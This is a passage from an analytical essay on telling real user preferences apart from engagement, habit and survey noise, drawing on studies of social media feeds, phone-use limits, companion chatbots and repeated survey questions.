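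More recent evidence raises doubts about replies in particular. In late 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Among Democrats, the correlation between people's own values and those in the posts they engaged with was .25 for likes, .41 for reposts and −.07 for replies. Among Republicans, it was .22, .28 and .06. These results fit the idea that many replies are confrontations, and a company that gives replies a heavy weight may end up showing people what they most want to argue with. They don't directly contradict the 93% in the table, because a person can be glad to have seen a post whose values she rejects, perhaps so that she can argue with it. The data on replies are also thin, since replies made up only 6.8% of roughly 960 recorded engagements.

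### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

Another approach is to ask people about the posts an algorithm has chosen for them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

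Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so, judged by engagement, they prefer it. When asked, they were much closer to indifferent. On average, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones expressed more hostility to the other side (by 0.24). Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. That conclusion fits the political tweets well but overstates the result for the feed as a whole.

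The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by her own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was bound to score well on stated preference because it was built from those answers, so its side effects are more interesting. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may want a feed like this, or the small pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents, especially as Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it. The re-ranking was also exploratory, unlike the main comparison, which the researchers had preregistered.

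In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked more closely at how people aged 18 to 24 experience such a gap. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to sources that the company NewsGuard rated reliable, but didn't engage with those sources any more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more into their feed.

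The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain it and excluded the four people who didn't show one, leaving a sample of 20. They also set a low threshold for a gap, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of post one coin or none, although an even split would be only 1.25 coins per post. The two tasks also differed in more than the preference they were meant to capture. One was rushed and didn't limit reactions, while the other was unhurried and a coin spent on one post couldn't go to another. Given how much people's rankings of bets changed between choosing and pricing, some of this gap may come from the tasks themselves.

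In later interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a popularity ranking even less than random feeds did. Unlike in the Twitter study, following people's judgements didn't reduce the mix of political views. But participants were deciding what somebody else ought to see, and they may judge their own feeds by different standards.

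### Whether coming back is a sign of value

Since session length is ambiguous, companies often look at whether people return. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta employees, proposed a survey question that asks viewers how likely they are to come back to the platform for more posts of the same kind. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, each given right after a video recommendation. For comparison, they separately asked whether a video had been worth people's time and whether it matched their interests.

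Answers to the new question correlated at .63 with answers about time well spent and at .58 with answers about interests. This is reasonable convergent evidence, although all three were single questions in the same kind of pop-up, and this shared method could explain part of the correlations. The new question's main advantage was that it improved predictions of whether people would come back the next day. A model that used their past behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding the new answers raised this to 83%. The other two questions added almost nothing.

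The result could mean that the new question is the best measure of value, but it could equally count against next-day return as a test. The woman with the nightly videos could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return and that the video was barely worth her time. The first answer would predict her behaviour better, but the second would be better evidence of whether the app is good for her. Asking people whether they will come back, and then checking whether they do, validates the question only as a forecast.

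In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so returning shows that a visit is worth more than nothing, but not how much more. The woman would return to either the cliffhanger feed or the varied feed, although one is worth three times as much to her as the other. If she opens the app out of habit, or because a friend has sent her a link, her return may not even show that the visit is worth anything to her.

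Meta also tested a feed that used predicted answers to the question. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Some of that fall was built in, because the model behind the predictions took signs of negative feedback as an input, so it isn't independent evidence that people liked the feed more. In the 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues complained that clicks and likes fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in 2026, they refer to future return instead and acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value for users.

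The same problem affects Meta's work on interests. After the company trained a model on the survey answers, 63.2% of the videos it identified as good matches really were, up from 48.3%. In a live test with over 10 million users, high ratings on the survey rose by 5.4%, and engagement and retention also improved. These are real gains in predicting what people will say about a video, but Meta judged success by the survey it had trained on and by how much people used the product, so it had no measure of value beyond what the system was already optimized for. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, is more cautious. It estimates how much recommendations add to viewing but makes no precise claims about whether viewers are better off, because the same choices could have different causes.

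### When choices are a better guide than words

People could instead write down what they want, which is now practical because AI systems can follow written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these from the earlier choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions. The agents' decisions could determine the participants' bonuses, so participants had good reason to take care.

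The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy that saw the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for the model with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they were informative. Two easy choices, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%. The informative pairs either offered similar average winnings or tested for well-known inconsistencies. For example, a person might choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Standard theory implies that she should favour the same prize both times, but many people switch.

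The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe their own preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a participant's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from using the choices directly. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often switched in questions like the one above, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words. Overall, choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Among participants for whom one agent worked better, 56% picked that agent when asked which should act for them, which was not reliably better than chance.

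This is good evidence against relying on a written description when a few well-chosen decisions could be used instead. Like the finding that clicks forecast behaviour better than ratings do, it is weaker evidence of what people really want, because Ellis and Huang tested both methods only on further choices of the same kind. That test suited their purpose, since choosing between lotteries involves little temptation and nobody had designed the lotteries to keep people playing. A video feed is more tempting and is designed to keep people watching. Ellis and Huang leave to future research the cases where people's choices favour the present over their own longer-term wishes, and note that it may then be unclear which preferences are the true ones.

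An AI agent given both a person's instructions and their past choices still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. When a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A company building the evening-planning assistant could therefore change how often it follows what users wrote over what they did last week just by switching models.

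## Separating habit from preference

An assistant that copies what its user did last week may reproduce her habits rather than her preferences. Suppose a woman who watches short videos every night has lost interest in them but still reaches for her phone out of habit when she gets into bed. Her viewing log will look much as it did when she enjoyed the videos, and an assistant that learns from it will keep lining up more.

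### What psychologists and economists mean by habit

*A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes habits as learned associations between an action and the circumstances in which someone has repeatedly performed it, such as a place or whatever she did just before. Those circumstances can then trigger the action directly, without first activating a goal. The association builds up slowly and barely weakens when the person's goals change or when she occasionally does something else, such as reading a book one evening after a year of watching videos.

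People can still override a habit. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) gives the example of a dieter who decides to eat only half the food on his plate. Researchers disagree about whether habits work without goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue against the view that a specific goal lies behind every human action. Researchers who hold that view might say that the woman reaches for her phone to escape boredom. Under either account, her viewing is poor evidence that she likes the videos.

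Economists define habit by its effect on later use. They treat it as a stock that past use builds up and that makes present use more appealing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write this as:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is use in period *t*, *s*ₜ is the stock at the start of that period, and *ρ* is the share that carries over to the next period. Each unit of stock adds *λ* units of use. For a group of phone apps and three-week periods, the estimates are 0.299 for *ρ* and 1.15 for *λ*.

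Suppose a video app introduces a bedtime notification that immediately makes people watch 10 more minutes a day. After three weeks, the extra stock is 0.299 × 10, or about 3. This adds another 3.4 minutes, so the notification now produces 13.4 extra minutes a day. The effect keeps growing:

| Three-week period | Extra stock at the start | Extra minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
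| 3 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| Long run | 8.4 | 19.6 |

The effect on engagement nearly doubles even though neither the notification nor the videos have improved. A company that keeps whatever raises long-run use will keep the notification. An algorithm trained on long-run use will tend to favour features like it, even if nobody set out to build a habit.

The same growth could also mean that people are getting more out of the app. Allcott and colleagues point out that past use may raise present use through cues, but also because people learn how to use a product or build up connections on it. AI tools may raise later use in another way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes, those who had used AI and then lost access performed worse and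 gave up more often than those who had never had it. If this carries over to everyday life, someone might use a chatbot more next month because she has become less willing to struggle through a problem alone. That would count as a habit under the economists' equation, but it needn't involve a cue.

### Changing the cue or the reward

The most direct way to test for a cue-driven habit is to change only the cue. If the woman charges her phone in the kitchen instead of by her bed and watches less, the sight of the phone may have been prompting her, or she may have only a mild preference for videos and not bother to get up for it. Moving the app's icon to a different spot on the same screen is a cleaner test, because finding it takes only a second or two. If a random half of users get the new layout and their viewing drops, the old position was probably a cue.

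Researchers first have to identify the cues. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked 11 knowledge workers in South Korea who used AI language models often and depended on them to go without the models for four days. Whenever they felt an urge to use one, they could record the situation and how they felt. Such a diary can suggest which cues to change, but it can't show that an urge is only a habit, since a person who is stuck on an email may have a good reason to want help.

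Another test is to lower the reward's value and see whether the behaviour continues. In the laboratory, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants that food, and then give it the lever again. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less. If it presses as much as before, the lever itself is probably triggering the action. Researchers usually withhold the food during this test so that the rat can't learn from the result of pressing.

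Testing for habit by making a reward less valuable is harder with an app. A company could show some users duller videos for a week, but they might keep scrolling because they hope to find a good one, which would be a reasonable way to pursue something they want. The size of the change matters too. In laboratory tasks, a mild drop in a reward's value often leaves cue-driven responses unaffected, while a large and complete one disrupts them. So a company that makes its videos only slightly worse may conclude that people are watching out of habit when a bigger change would have stopped them.

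### Paying people to stop for a while

Researchers can test for habit in the economists' sense by paying people to use an app less. If use stays low after the payments end, earlier use must have been sustaining later use in some way.

Allcott and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They installed an app that checked every five seconds what was on the screen, and they focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants used these for an average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers' later summaries call this social media use, although browsers accounted for 44 of those minutes.

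Researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily app use over 20 days, up to $150. This equals $2.50 for each hour off the apps. During the payment period, the group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group, a 39% reduction. The gap was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that.

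The equation reproduces these figures:

| Period | Reduction in stock | Predicted reduction in use | Observed reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in effect | 0 | – | 56 minutes a day |
| Weeks 1–3 afterwards | 0.299 × 56 = 16.7 | 1.15 × 16.7 = 19 | 19 |
| Weeks 4–6 afterwards | 0.299 × (16.7 + 19.3) = 10.8 | 1.15 × 10.8 = 12 | 12 |
| Weeks 7–9 afterwards | 0.299 × (10.8 + 12.4) = 6.9 | 1.15 × 6.9 = 8 | Not recorded |

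The agreement is not evidence for the equation, because the researchers calculated *ρ* and *λ* from these same reductions. The prediction of 8 minutes would have been the first test, but the study ended before it could be checked. The persistence is still good evidence that past use affects present use, whether or not the equation is correct.

Participants foresaw this, predicting that the payments would cut their use by 52 minutes a day and that some of the reduction would last. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have made the reduction easier by starting early. According to the model, people who fully took their habits into account would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. Participants cut theirs by only 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. They seem to have understood that their use was habitual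 but largely ignored this when deciding how much to use their phones.

We can't tell from a lasting reduction in Facebook use whether people had disliked using it. A participant might have broken a habit she was tired of, or she might have taken up running and now prefer it to Facebook.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) also measured how much people valued the product. They randomly assigned some participants to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those participants spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group did and put a lower price on access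 to it.

Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. If people ask for less money to give up Facebook after a month away from it, then the price a daily user asks for partly reflects her daily use. But the later price isn't necessarily the correct one. A smoker might pay less for a cigarette after quitting for a month, but a pianist might also pay less for a piano after a year without practising.

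### Offering people a limit

Researchers can test whether people use an app more than they want to by letting them restrict their own future use. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may want a limit, and may even pay for it, while someone happy with her use has no reason to accept one. Economists call it a self-control problem when a person uses more of something than she would have chosen in advance.

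In the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to these settings took effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend it at all.

The tool was optional, but 89% of participants set a limit at some point that would have cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than people without it, a reduction of 16%. About half of this time went to other apps on the same phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, and 58% would give up some money.

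People sometimes accept limits because they think the researchers want them to, or because they are curious. The researchers argue that neither motive is likely here, since participants kept their limits for weeks and those who wanted them most also reported more signs of addiction. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

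The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. To get this figure, the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. Using less now also weakens the habit later, so the effect nearly doubles in the model's long run, just as the effect of the bedtime notification did. That brings the reduction to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153 minutes.

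If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown during the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore much better supported than the 31% reduction. The 31% figure could still be too low, because the limits probably didn't remove all temptation and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger effects. It's also an average over very different people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates the effect at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

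The sample may not represent today's users either. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. It also predates much of the growth in short videos.

### A habit someone is glad to have

A volunteer might practise Spanish with his AI assistant for ten minutes after breakfast. He started because he wanted to learn the language, but now he opens the lesson without thinking. He forgets to practise if he skips breakfast, and a few dull lessons don't put him off. If researchers paid him to stop for three weeks, he would probably practise less afterwards. He has a habit by all of these tests, but he would also be annoyed if anyone took the lessons away.

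Habit concerns what starts an action, and preference concerns whether the person would rather do it than something else, so an action can be both habitual and preferred. A habit can be a convenient way for people to get what they want without having to decide again every morning. In Allcott and colleagues' model of phone use, people who formed no habits would use the six apps for 75 fewer minutes a day, about half their total use. The researchers don't count those minutes as a loss, because the habit may include useful learning.

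Unlike the woman with the videos, the Spanish learner would turn down a limit if offered one in advance, and he might set a reminder. Allcott and colleagues (2026) use this difference to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. People use an addictive feature but would choose in advance not to have it, while an engaging feature makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Viewing time alone can't distinguish the two, as with cliffhangers and variety in a video feed.

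People also turn down limits when they don't realise they have a problem. People in the comparison group of the 2020 experiment repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. From this error, the researchers estimated that participants foresaw about three quarters of their own temptation.

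Underestimating future temptation even slightly can greatly reduce what someone will pay for a limit. In the simplest version of the model, the loss from temptation is half the strength of the temptation multiplied by the extra use it causes. A person who foresees half of her temptation also foresees half of the extra use, so she expects a quarter of the true loss. If she foresees three quarters, she expects about 56% of it. If she foresees none, she won't pay anything for a limit, however much she overuses the app. Low demand for a company's screen-time tools therefore doesn't prove that its users are content. Such tools are also often hard to find. Only 5% of people in the 2020 study already used an app to limit their phone use, yet nearly everyone who got the guided tool set a limit.

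Researchers can help separate habit from preference by asking people to predict how much they will use an app, checking the usage log, and offering them a daily limit. If a man learning Spanish correctly predicts ten minutes a day and turns down the limit, he is probably happy with his habit. If a woman predicts 20 minutes of videos, watches for an hour and turns down the limit, her refusal is weak evidence that she is happy with hers. Researchers could show her the log and offer the limit again. Even a correct prediction isn't conclusive, because people sometimes foresee a problem but assume that no limit will help. The test also doesn't show whether she would endorse the habit after thinking it over.

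### Whether people form habits with AI chatbots

Recent studies haven't settled how much chatbot use is habitual. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence didn't match young adults' own reports of being dependent. One reason may be that people depend on chatbots in different ways. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes among users who escape into roleplay, users who treat the chatbot as a companion, and users who keep asking one question after another.

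*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test of falling rewards. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to create versions that did more or less to build a relationship with the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions.

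Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of growing dependency. This percentage means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would have shown that pattern if liking and wanting had each gone up or down at random. Comparing friendlier and colder versions of the AI is more informative, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. But the study measured "wanting" by how sad people said they felt when conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, so they may have been sorry to say goodbye without having formed a habit.

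Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, effectively ran the payment test in reverse, by paying people to start. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle, with a bonus for keeping it up. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked who had carried on without being paid. The word games make this a fairer test, because some people will carry on with almost anything they have done daily for three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano predicted that chatbot users would be no more likely to carry on than people who played the word games. Even a clear difference would not show whether people had formed a habit or enjoyed one activity more, and people assigned to a companion chatbot may not resemble those who seek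 one out.

In the most direct test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Participants had to be willing to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people most attached to the product. During the break, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person.

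Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending clearly less time on AI than the one-day group. That looks like the persistence Allcott and colleagues found with phones. But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. Recorded use varied a lot from person to person, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The records also covered only ChatGPT, and people may have cut back on other assistants. Or the long break may have changed how people thought about their AI use more than it changed the use itself. Zhao and colleagues would have had good evidence of a weakened habit from the survey alone, but almost none from the records alone.

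## Asking the same question twice: how unstable answers are, and why

Survey answers can disagree with each other as well as with usage records. A volunteer who switches from "friends" to "screen" during the eight weeks may have changed her mind, or she might give either answer on any day. Researchers can find out how common the second case is by asking a two-option question twice when nothing relevant has changed. The flip rate is the share of people who answer differently the second time.

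### How often people flip

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports on 59 online surveys. In most of them, participants saw a table describing two invented political candidates by attributes such as party, age and education, and picked one. They then did the same for several other pairs, usually three, before the original pair came up again.

Comparing the two answers is a fair test of stability only if nothing happened in between to give people a reason to change their answer, they don't remember the question or what they said, and those who drop out are as stable as those who stay. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because a long gap helps people forget but also gives them time to learn something new. Earlier researchers mostly waited weeks or months and lost participants. Jenke and King asked both questions within minutes and relied on the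 other pairs to stop people remembering.

The effort to keep participants from remembering their first choice seems to have worked. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeat. In a check with 106 people, those who said they remembered the pair were no better at recalling their choice than those who said they didn't. If some people did remember, they probably repeated their first choice to be consistent, so the true rate of changed answers is higher than the recorded one.

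Jenke and King report that an average of 23.0% of people across 53 surveys changed their answer when asked the same question again, although their chart of the results labels only 34 surveys. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the rate would have been 50%.

The researchers compared their results with a 1948 study in which voters reported their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Some voters missed the second interview, so the researchers could only estimate that the flip rate was between 11% and 33%. The midpoint is 22%, and they conclude that instability has hardly changed in three quarters of a century. The range is too wide to support that on its own, and some voters may have had good reasons to change their minds during the month. The researchers also found no trend in other published estimates, but those came from very different questions.

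According to the *Supplementary Appendix* (2026), the repeated question usually showed the two candidates in the opposite order. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand candidate flips every time the order is reversed, while someone who chooses at random flips only half the time. If 5% of participants always clicked on the left, they would account for 5 of the 23 points. If a researcher repeats a question without swapping the options, these people will look stable.

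### What changes the flip rate

People are more likely to flip, or change their answer when asked again, if they hurry. Jenke and King randomly limited how long participants could look at each pair of candidates. About half of those given two seconds flipped, compared with 26% of those given six. In surveys without a time limit, the rate levelled off at about 22% among people who took ten seconds or more. The rate was also higher among people who had been very preoccupied before the survey, by about 13 points, than among those who said they had not been preoccupied at all, 21% of whom flipped.

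Some questions are also much harder to answer consistently than others. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place their views on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. That figure isn't comparable with the 23%, because someone choosing at random among seven options would change their answer 86% of the time.

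Simulated people can't replace real ones in this kind of test. When Jenke and King had Anthropic's AI model Claude play 1,500 respondents, its answers were far more stable than those of the human respondents.

Better wording didn't seem to help. Four experiments compared older questions from a long-running American election survey with improved versions. The flip rate fell slightly for two questions and rose slightly for the other two. But each experiment split only 106 to 120 participants between the two versions. If a quarter of people flip, the difference between groups that small has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the researchers would usually have missed a drop from 25% to 15%.

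They also tested whether people flip because different thoughts come to mind each time. In the largest of these experiments, with 1,037 participants, some people read similar material each time before answering, such as quotations from politicians about the importance of young leaders. Reading it made no clear difference to the flip rate. But the quotations about young leaders shifted people's choices by 11 points the first time and hardly at all the second. The quotations evidently didn't put people in the same frame of mind both times, so the experiment is weak evidence that frame of mind doesn't matter.

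### Three older explanations

Converse thought that many survey respondents have no opinion, partly because their answers changed so much between interviews. He argued that these people pick an option almost at random to be polite. If they choose by coin toss, about half of them will change their answer the second time. A flip rate of 23% would then mean that 46% of people have no opinion on the question, assuming everyone else is perfectly consistent.

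The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people do have stable opinions, but that vague questions measure them badly. If he is right, combining several questions on the same subject should reveal the stability. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried this with American voters interviewed in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between voters' answers in the two years averaged .43 for single questions on economic policy and .61 for four questions combined. The increase is consistent with Achen's view but doesn't prove it, because averaging removes random noise whether it comes from the questions or from the people answering them.

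Comparing different people who answered the same questions is more informative. Freeder and colleagues sorted the voters by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue. The correlation between their answers in the two years was .88 among voters who knew this for all four issues and .36 among those who knew it for none. Both groups answered the same four questions, so a fault in the wording that affects everyone equally can't explain the gap. The wording may still contribute, because a question can be vaguer to someone who doesn't follow politics. The gap also doesn't show that knowledge makes opinions stable, since people who care about an issue may both hold steady views and learn where the candidates stand.

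Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, took a position between the other two. They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Considerations people have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. One teacher they interviewed strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

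A volunteer in the evening study might likewise think of a lonely weekend one day and a tiring week the next. Suppose 80% of her considerations favour friends and she answers based on the first one that comes to mind. She will say "friends" 80% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though her mix of considerations never changes.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used interviews from 1987 in which people answered three policy questions twice, a month apart, and described what had gone through their minds. People whose remarks across both interviews all pointed the same way gave the same answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced did so only 50% to 59% of the time, though this group had at most 11 people per question.

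Part of this pattern was almost guaranteed, because these people were explaining an answer they had just given, and anyone who flipped would naturally offer opposite reasons the second time. The link was weaker among participants who described their thoughts before answering, which avoids most of this problem. Their figures were 73% to 88% for people with consistent remarks and 54% to 63% for people with balanced ones. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker link mainly to errors in classifying the remarks. Zaller later acknowledged that the broader theory he built on such ideas overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

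### Whether "intrinsic stochasticity" explains the noise

Jenke and King think all three accounts miss a large part of the noise. They call this part intrinsic human stochasticity, meaning randomness in people themselves that researchers can sometimes reduce but never remove.

Their main evidence comes from eight experiments in which they told people which option was more likely to be better. In one, 215 people voted for four offices. For each office, candidate A had a three in four chance of being better "for you and the country", and candidate B had a one in four chance. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of picking the better candidate, but 45% of people divided their votes between A and B. Across the eight experiments, an average of 50.5% of people were inconsistent in this way.

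The researchers connect this to probability matching, a well-documented tendency to choose an option about as often as it is likely to be right. If A has a 75% chance of being the better candidate, someone who votes for A three quarters of the time picks the better candidate with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 75% for someone who always votes for A.

But a participant may divide her votes deliberately rather than at random. She may reason that B is probably the better candidate for one of the four offices and give B one vote. That is a mistake about probability, but she could repeat it exactly if asked again. She also remembers her earlier votes, so the experiment doesn't meet the researchers' own condition about memory. In another of the eight experiments, people split ten votes between two candidates in a single decision, which involves no repetition.

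Two of the experiments repeated a single choice after several other questions, but the candidates' odds had swapped by the second time, so anyone who missed the swap and chose A again would look inconsistent. The results are good evidence that many people don't simply choose the more likely option, but weaker evidence that people's answers contain randomness that nothing can remove.

Zaller and Feldman complained that "measurement error" was "essentially an alternative name for 'unexplained variance'". Jenke and King quote this complaint, but it also applies to their own term if that term covers whatever remains after other causes. They do identify causes, such as haste, worry and difficult questions, but these are ordinary ones that researchers can do something about, and a question's difficulty comes at least partly from the instrument. Jenke and King also accept that competing considerations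 may contribute to the randomness, so their account could include Zaller and Feldman's.

About 22% of people kept flipping however long they took, which is the best evidence for another cause. About 20% also flipped when the two candidates differed on every attribute in the table. Some people may still have found those two candidates almost equally appealing, because a candidate from their preferred party can have personal qualities they dislike. "Intrinsic stochasticity" therefore seems to be mostly a name for noise that remains when people answer carefully, and its cause is still unknown.

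### What flips do to a result

Suppose the question about evenings has a flip rate of 23% and nobody in the comparison group changes their preference. Of those 500 people, about 115 will still give a different answer at the end. Roughly 58 will switch their answer from friends to the screen and about as many will switch the other way, so the totals will barely change. A company that did the same count in the assistant group and interviewed only the people who had switched to the screen could easily collect dozens of stories about changes in preference that never happened.

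Noise also makes real differences look smaller. In the simplest model, each person has a fixed preference and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She flips if exactly one of her two answers is wrong:

Flip rate = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

A flip rate of 0.23 gives an *e* of about 0.13. If a share *s* of people truly prefer the screen, the share who say so is:

Recorded share = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*

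Recorded differences are therefore 1 − 2*e* times the true ones, or about 73% as large. If the model is right, the recorded gap of 10 points between the two groups in the invented study reflects a true gap of 13.6. The correction also widens the margin of error, from about 6 points either way to about 8, so the finding is no more certain than before.

The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer wrongly, whichever option they prefer, and that a mistake the first time doesn't make a mistake the second time more likely. Someone who misreads the question the same way both times doesn't change her answer, so her error doesn't show up in the flip rate.

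The two groups must also be equally noisy, because noise pulls every share towards 50%. If 36% of people in both groups truly prefer the screen, but the comparison group answers wrongly 13% of the time and the assistant group 23% of the time, the recorded shares will be 39.6% and 42.4%. That is a gap of almost three points between groups with the same preferences. Researchers should therefore measure the flip rate in each group.

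How to correct a result also depends on why people flip:

| Explanation | What a 23% flip rate means | What a recorded gap of 10 points means |
|---|---|---|
| Converse: some people have no opinion | 46% of people answer at random | A gap of 18.5 points among the 54% who have an opinion |
| Achen, simplified: the question is noisy | Everyone answers wrongly 13% of the time | A gap of 13.6 points in what people prefer |
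| Zaller and Feldman: people have conflicting considerations | People who lean one way sometimes answer the other way | A gap of 10 points in how often people would choose the screen |

Asking the question more times could help to separate the first two explanations. Suppose that 500 people answered the same question four times without remembering their earlier answers. If 46% of them had no opinion, about 86 people would give each answer twice. If everyone made mistakes equally often, only about 40 would.

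Repeating the question, however many times, cannot separate the second explanation from a version of the third. A person who misreports a fixed preference 13% of the time gives the same pattern of answers as a person who has no settled preference but leans one way 87% of the time. Whether a settled preference lies behind the answers is the old dispute about whether people construct preferences when asked. A cautious researcher would report the recorded gap as the main result and state the assumption behind any corrected figure.

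Jenke and King advise researchers to ask their most important question twice in the same survey. This is better than using the 23% figure, which comes mostly from choices between invented politicians. They also suggest filtering out people who answer too fast to have read the question or who arrive preoccupied. Filtering lowers the flip rate, but it also changes which people the result describes. About a third of their participants were fairly or very preoccupied, and such people might especially want an assistant that plans their evenings.

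### Separating noise from change with a third interview

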